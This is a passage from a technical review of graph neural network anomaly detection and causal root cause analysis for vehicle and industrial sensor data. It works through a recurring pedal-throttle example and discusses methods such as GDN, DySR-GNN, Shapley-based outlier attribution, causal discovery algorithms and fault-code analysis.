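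An operator would have found nothing wrong with the top-ranked signal and would have had to check its neighbours to find the attack, so the neighbours are the more useful part of this explanation. However, this is a single case, and Deng and Hooi don't report how often the attacked sensor is among the strongest neighbours.

The throttle example leads to the same kind of error. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, and after training the embeddings point at angles of 0° for the pedal, 20° for the throttle and 30° for the engine speed. The cosine similarity is then 0.94 for pedal and throttle, 0.98 for throttle and engine speed, and 0.87 for pedal and engine speed. Each signal keeps one neighbour, and its forecast is that neighbour's last reading. If the readings have been steady for a few time steps, the result is as follows.

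| Signal | Closest neighbour | Forecast | Reading | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedal | Throttle | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Throttle | Engine speed | 3.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Engine speed | Throttle | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The pedal ranks first, and the throttle is its neighbour. If the throttle valve has stuck, the fault is in the neighbour, not the top-ranked signal, as in the attack on WADI. GDN's links, like the attention links of Koistinen and colleagues, show only which signals the network uses to forecast which others. The throttle's closest neighbour is the engine speed because their embedding vectors are 10° apart, not because the engine moves the valve.

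Buchhorn, Santos-Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Graph neural network-based anomaly detection for river network systems*, change the last step of GDN to locate anomalies better. GDN uses one threshold for all sensors. Their version, GDN+, gives each sensor its own threshold, by default the 99th percentile of its neighbours' normalised errors in the validation data. Several sensors can then exceed their thresholds at once, and sensors in noisy and calm parts of the river can have different thresholds. They report better detection than GDN on data with many sensors. But because each threshold depends on the neighbours' errors, a mistaken link also distorts which sensors GDN+ names.

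### Given, learned and random graphs

Engineers can also supply the graph. In *Prior-Knowledge-Guided Graph Attention Network for Fault Diagnosis of Engine Valve Clearance*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) did so for an eight-cylinder diesel engine on a test bench. The nodes are short pieces of one vibration signal around five events in a cylinder's working cycle: the opening and closing of the intake and exhaust valves, and ignition. The links follow the order of the events, which is their only physical meaning. The researchers argue that graphs built from similarity can be unstable when data are scarce and may not match the physical mechanism.

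Bello, Chiarlone and colleagues (2026), in *GNNs for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, tested how much the choice of graph matters. They ran GDN and a simpler graph convolutional network (GCN) without attention on SWaT with several graphs. One followed the plant's layout and linked sensors that are in the same stage or measure similar quantities. Another used links that a statistical method inferred from the data, and another was random.

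The table shows a version of the area under the precision-recall curve that tolerates slightly misplaced labels. Higher values are better.

| Graph | GCN | GDN |
|---|---|---|
| Every sensor linked to every other | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Plant layout | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Learned by GDN | – | 0.73 |
| Inferred statistically | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The simpler network detected anomalies better with a random graph than with the plant's real layout. GDN did about as well with a random graph as with a fully connected one, and only slightly better with the real layout, probably because attention can reduce the weight of useless neighbours. On a second dataset of twelve measurements from a mobile phone operator, GDN did best with the random graph. A good detection score is therefore not evidence that the links are correct.

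The explanations depended more on the graph. During an attack on the flow meter FIT401, GDN with the plant layout gave the highest score to another flow meter, FIT601, but its strongest attention links were concentrated among the flow meters, including FIT401. With other graphs, the strongest links were scattered across unrelated sensors. Bello and colleagues conclude that a known layout makes the attention weights easier to interpret.

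This is true for a reader, but the layout only allowed links between sensors of the same kind or stage. The layout therefore caused some of the concentration on flow meters, and that part doesn't show that the network found the relation itself. Comparing the attention weights with a random choice of neighbours from the allowed links would show how much the weights add. Every model also ranked the attacked sensor among the highest, including a recurrent network without a graph.

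A known layout may help more by limiting smearing, where an anomaly at one sensor worsens the forecasts for others. When an anomaly occurred at a pressure sensor in the plant's fifth stage, GDN's other forecasts stayed stable, but the recurrent network also began to forecast a pump in the second stage badly. Bello and colleagues show this for one anomaly, so it isn't clear how often the benefit occurs.

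They also found that the usual scores hide missed attacks. SWaT contains one long attack and many short ones. With all sensors linked, GDN flagged 75% of the attacked moments with almost no false alarms, but scored only 0.07 on a recall measure that treats each attack as a unit. Most of the short attacks would have produced no alarm to explain.

### Naming the broken relation

If the relation between the pedal and the throttle breaks, a ranking of sensors still has to place one above the other. Ozgunay and colleagues instead look for broken relations by comparing attention weights before and after further training on faulty data. They argue that abnormal readings are often symptoms of a fault elsewhere, since a leaking pipe changes the readings of several healthy sensors.

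To build their graph, they train a small network for each sensor to forecast its next reading from the past readings of all sensors. A penalty removes inputs that don't improve the forecast, and the remaining inputs become directed links. The graph and the sensor embeddings stay fixed during further training, so changes in the attention weights can't come from changes in the graph.

To find the symptoms, the software then counts how often each sensor exceeds its own threshold during the fault. It sorts the sensors by this count and splits the list at the largest gap between neighbouring counts.

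The software follows the links backwards from each symptom until it reaches a sensor without symptoms. At least one link on these paths must be broken, or the symptom would have no explanation. A diagnosis is a minimal set of links that includes at least one from each symptom's paths. The software ranks diagnoses by the average change in their links' attention weights.

In the throttle example, suppose the graph runs from pedal to throttle to engine speed, and that the throttle and engine speed are symptoms. The throttle's only path is the link from the pedal, and the engine speed's path contains that link and the one from the throttle. The pedal–throttle link is enough to explain both symptoms, so the engine speed is treated as a consequence and needs no separate explanation. This explanation is better than a ranking that puts the pedal first, because it identifies the mismatch between the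 pedal and throttle signals. It also doesn't depend on the direction of the link, and the software treats links in opposite directions as one relation. A mechanic would still have to check both ends of the link, although the method assumes that the sensors are intact.

Longer diagnoses are harder to rank. In a simulated chemical plant, one fault changed the ratio of two ingredients in a feed. The three highest-ranked diagnoses each contained three links, two of which they shared. The attention weights on the shared links changed by 0.82 and 0.14, while the weight on the third link changed by 0.04, 0.02 or 0.01, depending on the diagnosis. The average changes were therefore 0.333, 0.327 and 0.323, which gives little reason to prefer the first diagnosis.

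Only the first diagnosis includes the flow of ingredient A, which earlier work had identified as the root cause. The flow appears there through the link that changed by 0.04. This is weak evidence for the method, though Ozgunay and colleagues take it as support.

The method also needs clear symptoms. Its detector had an average F1 score of 0.70 across 20 simulated faults, against 0.31 for GDN, but it scored below 0.2 on three faults with weak effects, which would leave little information for diagnosing them.

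Other detectors let the graph change and treat the change as a sign of an anomaly. *Contrast to Detect* (2026) compares successive graphs, and *GSLAD* (2026) looks for anomalies among the learned graph structures. On SWaT, *DARTs* (2025) found that the graphs from normal test data matched those from training, while the graph from an anomalous segment looked different. An engineer could use such a comparison to see which links appeared or vanished, but several links may change at once, and the comparison doesn't show which changed first.

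### DySR-GNN: locating faults on a vehicle test bench

*DySR-GNN* (Ouarrad, Abboush and Rausch, 2026) applies a changing graph of sensor relationships to vehicle faults. Its Dynamic Sensor-Relationship Graph Neural Network is trained on labelled faults to locate a fault, but it doesn't detect whether one is present.

The data come from a hardware-in-the-loop bench, which combines a simulated car with real control hardware and which the same group used in its other fault studies. Each of the nine faulty recordings lasts about 100 seconds, with the fault active from second 25 to second 65. Faults can be in the accelerator pedal position, the steering-wheel angle, the engine speed or the throttle position. Three recordings contain a single fault, in the pedal, the steering or the engine speed, and the other six cover every possible pair. None has a throttle fault alone, so the recordings don't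 include the situation in the throttle example.

The researchers kept 30 of about 60 recorded signals, removing those that were constant or redundant. They cut the fault periods into two-second windows that start one second apart. This gave 39 windows per recording and 351 in total.

The network processes each window in four steps:

1. A small network, the same for all signals, condenses each signal's readings into 64 numbers. The software combines them with a learned embedding that identifies the signal.
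2. From this combination, the network derives a second list for each signal and computes the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ of every pair. It rescales the similarities to link weights between 0 and 1 with $w_{ij} = (s_{ij}+1)/2$. Each signal keeps its five strongest links.
3. Two message-passing steps mix the signals along the links, and each node's earlier values are added back after each step.
4. A small scoring network takes the final lists of the four candidate signals and gives each a separate probability of being at fault.

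The software averages these probabilities over a recording's 39 windows and names every location that reaches 0.5.

Overlapping windows from one recording are nearly identical, so a random split between training and test data would make the task too easy. Ouarrad and colleagues therefore held out whole recordings. In each round, they trained on seven recordings, used one to decide when to stop training and tested on the remaining one. Nine rounds with three random seeds each gave 27 tests. Every recording has a different set of faults, so each test also required the network to recognise a combination absent from its training data.

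An exact match means that the network named all the faulty locations and no others.

| Model | Graph | Exact match | Tests out of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-LSTM, a conventional time-series network | None | 7.4% | 2 |
| Static GCN | Learned, the same for all windows | 66.7% | 18 |
| Static GAT, which adds attention | Learned, the same for all windows | 74.1% | 20 |
| DySR-GNN | Rebuilt for every window | 85.2% | 23 |

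The graph may not account for all of the jump from 7.4% to 66.7%, because the models differ in other ways. The graph models keep a separate list for each signal and score each candidate from its own list, which the conventional network apparently doesn't do. This alone could help them recognise new combinations of faults. Testing DySR-GNN without any links would show how much the graph contributes, but Ouarrad and colleagues don't report such a test.

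The comparison between changing and fixed graphs is better controlled, because the static GCN shares most of its design with DySR-GNN. The difference is five of 27 tests against the static GCN and three against the static GAT. None of the paired statistical tests was significant, and the p-value for exact matches was 0.25 in both comparisons.

The p-value is so high because there are only nine recordings. The test flips the signs of the differences between the two models in every possible way and counts how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one. If the models differ on only three recordings and the same model does better on all three, two of the eight possible sign patterns are that extreme, which gives a p-value of 0.25. The reported value would therefore fit an advantage on just three recordings. Ouarrad and colleagues describe the advantage as consistent but not statistically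 significant.

The task was also easier than diagnosis on the road because the researchers supplied the period in which the fault was active and the four possible locations. In a car, another detector would have to raise the alarm first, and the method could only assign a brake sensor fault to one of the four known locations or to none. Ouarrad and colleagues list both restrictions as limitations, along with the lack of testing outside the bench.

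### Why the graph gives no direction

The links in DySR-GNN show which signals exchanged information. In a recording with steering and throttle faults, DySR-GNN often linked the steering-wheel angle to a signal that appears to measure the car's lateral deviation, and it linked several fuel signals to each other. The throttle's neighbours included manifold and temperature signals, but these neighbours changed during the recording.

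Across all nine recordings, graphs from consecutive windows shared on average 69% of the links that appeared in either. Consecutive windows share half their data, so the graphs may change faster than this figure suggests. Ouarrad and colleagues don't report whether the three random seeds produced the same links, or whether removing a link would change the diagnosis. An engineer therefore can't tell which links mattered for the diagnosis.

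Ouarrad and colleagues state that the graph isn't causal. The cosine similarity of pedal and throttle is the same whichever signal comes first. Keeping only each signal's five strongest links can make a link one-way, because the throttle may be among the pedal's five closest signals without the reverse being true. DySR-GNN removes this difference by giving both directions the larger of the two weights.

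Similarity also can't show whether one signal causes the other. For example, the four wheel speeds are nearly equal because the car's motion determines all of them, not because one causes another.

DySR-GNN can tell a pedal fault from a throttle fault because it is trained on labelled recordings. Engineers disturbed the pedal in some and the throttle in others, and the model learns how the 30 signals differ between them. Without such examples, a link between pedal and throttle fits a stuck valve and a false pedal signal equally well. Knowing that the pedal controls the throttle would at least rule out the reverse explanation. Ouarrad and colleagues mention a graph network for intelligent vehicles that builds in such causal constraints.

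## Causal graphs and root causes

In a learned sensor graph, the pedal and throttle each help to forecast the other, although in the car the pedal influences the throttle but not the reverse. A causal graph records this direction with arrows from each cause to its direct effects, as in pedal → throttle → engine speed. Software can use the arrows to check whether each signal behaved normally given its causes.

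### Observing a value and forcing it

In recordings of normal driving, a throttle reading of 3 comes with a pedal reading near 3. If a mechanic pushes the throttle valve to 3 by hand, the engine speeds up but the pedal doesn't move. Forcing a value like this is an intervention, written with "do". $P(\text{pedal} \mid \text{throttle}=3)$ is the distribution of pedal readings when the throttle happens to be at 3, and $P(\text{pedal} \mid do(\text{throttle}=3))$ is the distribution after someone forces the throttle to 3.

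A valve that sticks open is an unplanned intervention, but a detector trained on normal driving learns only the association between the pedal and the valve. This is why the averaging autoencoder ranked the pedal first.

A structural causal model describes how each signal arises. Each signal $X_j$ is a function of its direct causes $PA_j$ (its "parents" in the graph) and of its own noise $N_j$, which stands for everything else that affects it:

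$$X_j = f_j(PA_j, N_j) .$$

The noise terms are independent of each other. Suppose that in the example the equations are

$$\text{throttle} = \text{pedal} + N_T, \qquad \text{engine speed} = \text{throttle} + N_E ,$$

and that both noise terms have a standard deviation of 0.5. At the alarm, the throttle noise is 3 − 0 = 3, or six standard deviations. The engine speed noise is 3.5 − 3 = 0.5, or one standard deviation. The engine speed has the highest reading, but it is close to what the open throttle should produce.

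The root cause is the signal whose own equation stopped holding, which here is the throttle. It need not be at the top of the graph. The graph also limits how specific the diagnosis can be, because a stuck valve and a forged command both appear as throttle noise. An engineer could separate them by adding the commanded throttle position as a fourth signal between pedal and throttle. A forged command would then break the command's equation, and a stuck valve would break the throttle's.

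### Sharing an outlier score among the noise terms

In a longer chain, several noise values may be unusual at once, and an engineer wants to know how much each contributed to the final effect. Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues (2022), in *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers*, developed a method for this. The user chooses a target signal with an unusual value $x$, and the software converts the value into an outlier score:

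$$S(x) = -\log P\{\tau(X) \ge \tau(x)\} .$$

Here $\tau$ is any measure of how extreme a value is, such as its distance from the average. Like the p-values of reconstruction errors, these scores can be compared across signals with different units.

The software then shares the score among the noise terms with Shapley values. To remove a signal's contribution, it redraws that signal's noise from the normal distribution, keeps the other noise values from the alarm, and recalculates everything downstream. The engine speed therefore follows any new throttle value, which avoids the mismatched readings that KernelSHAP can produce. If $q(I)$ is the probability of a target at least as extreme as the observed one after redrawing the noise terms in the set $I$, the contribution of signal $j$ is

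$$C(j \mid I) = \log \frac{q(I)}{q(I \cup \{j\})} ,$$

averaged over all orders in which the software can redraw the terms.

In the throttle example, engine speed is a poor target. If a fifth of normal readings reach 3.5, the score for engine speed is only 1.6, which leaves little to explain. A better target is the gap between engine speed and pedal, which is 3.5 at the alarm and equals $N_T + N_E$.

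| Noise terms redrawn | Probability of a gap of at least 3.5 | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Engine speed | 0.16 | 1.8 |
| Throttle | 0.000000001 | 20.7 |
| Both | 0.0000004 | 14.8 |

The throttle contributes 20.7 if the software redraws it first and 14.8 − 1.8 = 13.0 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 16.9. The engine speed contributes 1.8 if it comes first and 14.8 − 20.7 = −5.9 if it comes second, so its share is −2.0. Apart from rounding, the shares add up to the gap's score of 14.8. The engine speed's share is negative because its noise was only 0.5, so the throttle supplied more of the gap than it otherwise would have.

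Budhathoki and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 random causal graphs with linear equations. They learned the equations from 2,000 normal samples per graph, then raised one to five noise terms to between three and five standard deviations. The method ranked the true causes better than a simple ranking of the signals by how far each was from its average. When they deleted 10%, 20% or 40% of the arrows before learning the equations, the method's ranking got worse but stayed at least as good as the simple one. They didn't test reversed arrows, which can worsen the ranking more.

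The shares also don't measure how far a repair would move the target. Suppose a signal $X$ drives a signal $Y$, and their noise values are equally unusual. Their shares are then equal, even if the noise in $X$ moves $Y$ ten times as far as $Y$'s own noise does. An appendix to the paper gives unequal shares for this case, but only because of an algebra error. According to Budhathoki and colleagues, such counterintuitive results become weaker as the number of signals grows.

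A fault can also change the strength of an arrow. If the throttle opens twice as far as it should for a given pedal position, its noise is 0 with the pedal released and 3 with the pedal at 3, although the fault is the same. *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (2023) therefore extends the method so that arrows as well as signals can be root causes.

### What a wrong arrow does

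Suppose someone draws the graph as pedal → engine speed → throttle and estimates new equations from the same normal recordings, in which the pedal position varies far more than the noise. In this graph, the pedal is the direct cause of the engine speed, whose noise combines the two original noise terms and has a standard deviation of 0.71. The table shows how many standard deviations each reading is from the value predicted from its causes.

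| Graph | Pedal | Throttle | Engine speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| pedal → throttle → engine speed | ordinary | 6 | 1 |
| pedal → engine speed → throttle | ordinary | about 1 | 4.9 |
| engine speed → throttle → pedal | about 6 | about 1 | ordinary |

The readings are the same in every row, but each graph leads to a different root cause. With the graph in the second row, the method of Budhathoki and colleagues assigns the whole score of 14.8 to the engine speed, so a mechanic would start looking for an engine fault.

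The damage depends on which arrows are wrong. If only the arrow between throttle and engine speed is reversed, and the pedal still points to the throttle, the graph gives the throttle two causes. The throttle's expected value is then 1.75, halfway between the values the two causes predict. The reading of 3 is 3.5 standard deviations above that, so the throttle still stands out, but less clearly.

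Orchard, Faller and Janzing (2026), in *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events*, use this sensitivity to test a graph. They start from a fault with a known root cause. If the graph is correct, every other signal must look normal given its causes. One of their tests takes the most unusual of the $L$ other signals, with outlier score $S_{\max}$, and calculates the p-value

$$p = 1 - \left(1 - e^{-S_{\max}}\right)^{L} .$$

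Suppose engineers deliberately open the throttle on a test bench and get the readings from the example. Under the correct graph, the engine speed is one standard deviation off, and 32% of normal readings are at least that far off. $p$, the chance that at least one of the two signals other than the throttle is this far off, is 0.53, so the readings are consistent with the graph. Under the graph pedal → engine speed → throttle, the engine speed is 4.9 standard deviations off and $p$ is about 0.0000015, so this one injected fault is enough to reject that graph.

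The test needs a fault that engineers choose in advance, because picking a recording for its odd values would bias the result. Orchard, Faller and Janzing also give a version for unknown root causes, which requires only an upper limit on how many there are. On measurements from a laboratory device with known physics, their tests rejected the given graph no more often than expected by chance. The tests often rejected causal graphs drawn by a widely used method for cloud software.

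### Finding a root cause without the graph

If nobody knows the graph, it is tempting to choose the signal with the highest outlier score. *Graph-Free Root Cause Analysis* (2026) notes that methods without a graph commonly assume that the root cause has the highest score. There is a reason for this assumption. Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues (2019), in *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers*, an early version of the 2022 work, show that for two signals $X$ and $Y$

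$$P\{S(Y) \ge c + \Delta \mid S(X) \ge c\} \le e^{-\Delta} .$$

If the cause has a score of at least $c$, the probability that the effect's score is at least $c + 5$ is at most 0.7%. Smaller differences are common, though. In the paper's example, $Y = X + N$, where $X$ and $N$ both have a standard deviation of 1. If $X = 2$ and $N = 1$, then $Y = 3$, which is 2.1 standard deviations from its mean, compared with 2 for $X$. $Y$ is therefore the stronger outlier, even though $X$ contributed more to it and a noise value of 1 is not unusual.

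*Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge* (Orchard, Okati and colleagues, 2025) justifies ranking signals by highest score when there is a single root cause and the graph has at most one route between any two signals. Signals in cars are often connected by more than one route. For example, the pedal can affect engine torque through both the throttle and the ignition timing. If the graph is known, the paper's method selects the signal whose score most exceeds that of its highest-scoring parent. It needs only the score of each signal by itself. This helps because the equations linking signals are least reliable for combinations of readings that normal driving never produced, and faults create those combinations.

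Scoring each signal alone fails in the throttle example. If a quarter of normal throttle readings reach 3 and a fifth of engine speed readings reach 3.5, the throttle scores 1.4, the engine speed 1.6 and the pedal 0. Choosing the highest score wrongly identifies the engine speed as the root cause. Choosing the largest rise in score correctly identifies the throttle, but the throttle scores at least 1.4 in a quarter of all normal driving, so its score is not evidence of a fault. These methods need an anomaly that is visible in at least one signal by itself.

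Scores can also provide evidence about the direction of an arrow. The 2024 version of the paper describes a case in which $X$ has a score of 10 and $Y$ a score of 5. If $X$ causes $Y$, one failure in $X$ is enough to explain both scores. If $Y$ causes $X$, something must have gone wrong in both, so the arrow from $X$ to $Y$ is more plausible. However, software that estimates scores by counting more extreme readings needs at least 22,000 recorded values to reach a score of 10.

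### The same readings with a false pedal signal

So far, the causal analysis has assumed that every reading is accurate. If the driver is pressing the pedal to 3 while the pedal sensor reports 0, the throttle and engine speed are normal, and only the pedal reading is wrong. Even with the correct graph, the software calculates a throttle noise of six standard deviations because it uses the false reading.

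*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) adds a second layer to the model to represent measurement errors. Each signal has a true value and a recorded one, and the arrows between signals connect only the true values. A measurement error therefore changes only the recorded value, while a mechanistic anomaly changes the true value and everything downstream of it. The method selects the explanation with the fewest failures.

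For the throttle alarm, a stuck valve and a false pedal reading are each a single failure. If a broken part is equally likely to produce any value within the normal range, the likelihood of a stuck valve is proportional to how often the pedal is near 0 in normal driving, and the likelihood of a false pedal reading is proportional to how often the throttle is near 3. If the pedal is near 0 three times as often as the throttle is near 3, the stuck valve is three times as likely as the false reading. That ratio reflects driving habits and would be the same for every alarm with these readings. Failure rates for pedal sensors and throttle valves would improve the estimate, but they aren't specific to this car either.

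Many accelerator pedals have two separate sensor tracks, so a further measurement can settle the question. If the second track reads 3, a false value on the first explains all the readings, whereas a stuck valve would also require an error on the second. If the second track reads 0, the pedal is probably up and the fault is in the throttle or its command. The second track helps only as far as it is independent of the first. A shared connector can fail for both, and an intruder can forge a message that carries both values.

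Suhr and colleagues point out that their model fails when a recorded value feeds into the next step. If the control unit calculates the throttle command from the false 0, the throttle stays closed. The false-pedal explanation therefore holds only if the driver's input reaches the throttle by another route, for example if the control unit reads the pedal directly and only the value on the CAN bus is false.

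At the end of a causal chain, no method can distinguish a faulty sensor reading from a real change in the variable. For example, if the graph contains nothing that engine speed affects, a wrong engine speed reading looks the same as a real change in engine speed. Adding vehicle speed to the graph would help while the car is in gear.

Suhr and colleagues tested their method on data with known root causes. On measurements from a laboratory device, it found 90% of the root causes of medium-strength anomalies when it had the true graph, but did worse with a graph learned from data. For strong anomalies, an autoencoder combined with Shapley values did as well as their method with the true graph and better than their method with the learned one. They suggest that a fault has little chance to spread in the device because no chain in its graph has more than two arrows. A causal graph is more useful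 in a car, where a pedal fault may affect the throttle, then the engine speed, then the vehicle speed.

### Where causal graphs come from

Engineers who designed the car know many of the arrows. The control software calculates the throttle command from the pedal position, so that arrow is certain as long as the software runs as designed. Physical relations, such as the effect of air flow on torque, are also well understood. Engineers tend to miss unintended connections, such as two sensors that share a power supply.

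Known causal directions can also constrain a neural network. According to Ouarrad and colleagues, Chen and colleagues built causal constraints into a graph attention network that interprets anomalies and diagnoses root causes in intelligent vehicles. Such a constraint can prevent a network from treating engine speed as a cause of pedal position.

Engineers can find the direction of arrows in a causal graph by injecting faults. On a hardware-in-the-loop bench, they can disturb the pedal signal and record what changes, then do the same with the throttle. If the throttle reacts to the pedal but the pedal doesn't react to the throttle, the arrow runs from pedal to throttle. This result holds only for the simulated car and the faults the engineers tried. A strong disturbance can also trigger a fail-safe mode, in which the control unit limits the throttle. The graph would then include an arrow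 that doesn't exist in normal driving.

Without interventions, software has to infer the arrows from recordings. Granger causality relies on time order. As *Causal Disentanglement Learning for Accurate Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* defines it, signal $j$ causes signal $i$ if the past of $j$ reduces the uncertainty about $i$ beyond what the past of $i$ already does:

$$\mathrm{Var}(x_{i,t} \mid \text{past of } i) > \mathrm{Var}(x_{i,t} \mid \text{past of } i \text{ and } j) .$$

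One signal Granger-causes another if its past improves forecasts of the other. When a car drives over a bump, the front suspension moves shortly before the rear, so the front Granger-causes the rear. But compressing the front springs by hand would not make the rear move the same way, because the unmeasured road surface causes both movements. Sampling can also hide a real cause. If the throttle follows the pedal within 20 milliseconds but the recording has one row every 100 milliseconds, both change in the same row, and the pedal's past may add little to a forecast of the throttle. Lv and colleagues, who built Granger causality into their chemical-plant model, call identifying root causes from causal graphs an open issue.

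Conditional independence tests work without time order. The PC algorithm, a standard method of this type, starts with a line between every pair of signals. It removes a line if the two signals are unrelated once other signals are taken into account, then tries to turn the remaining lines into arrows. In the throttle example, the pedal adds no information about the engine speed once the throttle is known, so the line between pedal and engine speed disappears. This rules out pedal → engine speed → throttle, which would remove the line between pedal and throttle instead.

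The tests cannot distinguish pedal → throttle → engine speed from its reversal, engine speed → throttle → pedal. Both chains imply the same independence, so they fit normal recordings equally well. But under the reversed chain, the pedal is the root cause, deviating by about six standard deviations. More recordings of normal driving would not show which chain is correct, but a single injected throttle fault would refute the reversed one.

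Causal discovery from independence tests usually rests on two assumptions, which Suhr and colleagues also make. Causal sufficiency means that no unmeasured signal affects two or more of the measured ones. Faithfulness means that two signals are independent in the data only if the graph implies it. Cruise control violates faithfulness because it opens the throttle on a climb just enough to hold the speed. The recordings may then show almost no relation between throttle and vehicle speed, and a test would wrongly remove the arrow between them.

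Unmeasured signals do less harm if engineers already know the equations that relate the measured ones. Budhathoki and colleagues applied their method to four days of extreme flow at a river station in England, just below the point where three rivers meet. Weather affects all the stations and was not in the data, so estimating the equations from the recordings would have given biased results. The researchers therefore assumed that the water measured upstream reaches the lower station, and treated any difference between the upstream and downstream flows as the lower station's noise. The peaks upstream explained almost all of the extreme flows. Engineers could similarly take some of a car's equations from its control software.

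Feedback loops are harder to handle because the methods described so far mostly assume a graph without loops. When the driver's foot is off the pedal, the control unit adjusts the throttle to hold the idle speed, so throttle and engine speed affect each other. Schkoda and Janzing (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs*, study linear systems with loops and an unknown graph. They can narrow the candidates to the true root cause and any of its direct causes that lie on a loop with it. At idle, the shortlist would contain both throttle and engine speed, whether the fault was in the throttle or the engine.

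### Three discovery algorithms in vehicle assembly

Carmakers also use causal graphs in their factories. *Anwendung von Causal-Discovery-Algorithmen zur Root-Cause-Analyse in der Fahrzeugmontage* (Poßner, Bahr and colleagues, 2024), a study with authors from BMW, examines why workers make mistakes when screwing in a certain component. The data cover 96,555 vehicles with 679 yes-or-no attributes. Most describe the vehicle, such as its model, engine and optional equipment. Eight describe how strenuous the work is and how much time the schedule allows, and one records whether the mistake occurred.

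The researchers kept only the 25 vehicle properties that correlated strongly with workload or time, which left 34 attributes. They assumed that vehicle properties affect workload and time, and that these affect mistakes. This removes properties that cause mistakes in some other way, for instance because a part is hard to see. The arrows into workload and time are also unsurprising, because the researchers calculated both from the assembly steps each vehicle's properties require.

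To compare algorithms, Poßner and colleagues simulated data with the same three layers and known arrows. They tested the PC algorithm and two others that search for a whole matrix $A$ of link strengths at once. One of these, NO TEARS, uses a function that is zero only when the graph contains no loops:

$$h(A) = \mathrm{tr}\left(e^{A \circ A}\right) - d .$$

Here $d$ is the number of attributes and $A \circ A$ is the matrix with every entry squared. Powers of this matrix add up the strengths of paths through the graph. Paths that return to their starting point appear on the diagonal, which the trace sums. DAGMA replaces this function with one that is faster to compute on large graphs. The table shows averages over 25 simulated datasets of 100,000 vehicles each.

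| Algorithm | Learned arrows that were correct | True arrows found | F1 score | Running time, PC = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAGMA | 93% | 51% | 0.66 | 234 |
| PC | 48% | 83% | 0.61 | 1 |
| NO TEARS | 45% | 12% | 0.19 | 16 |

More data helped only PC, whose F1 score was 0.45 with 500 vehicles. DAGMA scored 0.66 with both 500 and 100,000 vehicles. Poßner and colleagues recommend DAGMA when running time doesn't matter, and PC for large datasets when experts can remove the false arrows. They report no graph for the real vehicles, so the study doesn't show what caused the mistakes.

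The data are also easier than signals from a moving car, because each vehicle is a separate case without feedback and the order of the layers is known. Even so, the best algorithm missed half of the arrows. If the arrow from pedal to throttle were missing, the throttle would have no causes in the graph. The software would then compare the throttle's reading of 3 with all normal throttle readings, among which 3 is ordinary, and find nothing wrong.

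## Root causes from fault codes and vehicle software

The methods so far work on signals such as the throttle opening, which have a value at every moment. Cars also record events, such as the fault code a control unit stores when a self-check fails. A car's fault codes form a sequence ordered by time, and they can separate cases that look identical in the three readings of the throttle example. Suppose a control unit stores code T when the throttle valve doesn't follow its command, and code P when the pedal's two sensor tracks disagree. A stuck valve then produces T, one faulty pedal track produces P, and a forged command that the valve obeys produces neither.

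One defect can trigger a long series of codes, many of them unimportant. Carmakers' experts therefore write Boolean rules that turn combinations of codes into error patterns, which stand for known defects. The pattern "throttle valve stuck" might require code T to be present and code P to be absent. Real rules are longer. *One-Shot Multi-Label Causal Discovery in High-Dimensional Event Sequences* (Math, Schön and Lienhart, 2025) gives one with eight codes. It requires two specific codes, at least one code from each of two pairs, and the absence of at least one code from a third pair.

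Writing such rules by hand takes a lot of work, and experts keep changing them. Math, who works at BMW, and colleagues at Augsburg University have developed a series of methods that use recorded sequences to find the codes behind an error pattern. Their data contain about 29,100 different codes and 474 error patterns, and a typical sequence has about 150 codes.

### Testing one code

The methods reuse two neural networks from *Harnessing Event Sensory Data for Error Pattern Prediction in Vehicles* (2024). CarFormer predicts the next code from the earlier ones. EPredictor estimates, after every code, how likely each error pattern is. The 2025 method, called OSCAR, compares these estimates before and after a code to test whether the code is a cause of the pattern. With invented probabilities, the test of code T goes as follows:

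1. EPredictor processes the codes before T and gives "throttle valve stuck" a probability of $q = 0.05$.
2. It processes the same codes plus T, and the probability rises to $p = 0.60$.
3. The software calculates the information gain, which measures how far the two estimates are apart:

$$G = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q} .$$

4. CarFormer generates 68 plausible variations of the earlier codes. The software repeats the first three steps for each one and averages the gains, so that one peculiar history doesn't decide the result.
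5. The software does the same for the other codes in the sequence. T counts as a cause if its gain exceeds the average gain by more than 2.75 standard deviations.

Here the gain for T is 1.14. A low-voltage code that raises the probability only from 0.05 to 0.06 has a gain of 0.001. In theory, any gain above zero would show that the code matters, but the networks' estimates are never exact, so the test needs a threshold. This threshold depends on the other codes in the sequence, so the test selects the codes that stand out most. At most 12% of the codes can exceed it, even if the rule contains more.

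The gain also depends on the order of the codes. Suppose the rule requires T and another code U, and U follows T in 95% of cases. T raises the pattern's probability from 0.05 to 0.95, a gain of 2.65. U then raises it from 0.95 to 1, a gain of only 0.05. The test would find T and probably miss U, although the rule requires both.

The gain is always positive, so it doesn't show whether a code makes the pattern more or less likely. A second number, which Math and colleagues call the causal indicator, is the pattern's probability with the code minus its probability without it. P would have a negative indicator for "throttle valve stuck".

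### From one car to many

OSCAR explains one sequence at a time. *Towards Practical Multi-label Causal Discovery in High-Dimensional Event Sequences* (Math and Lienhart, 2025) presents CARGO, which finds the general causes of a pattern by running the same test on many sequences and keeping the codes that the test selects often enough. Keeping every code selected at least once captured 84% of the correct codes, but most of the codes kept were wrong. CARGO therefore sets a high cut-off for rare patterns, where a few chance results have a large effect, and a low one for common patterns.

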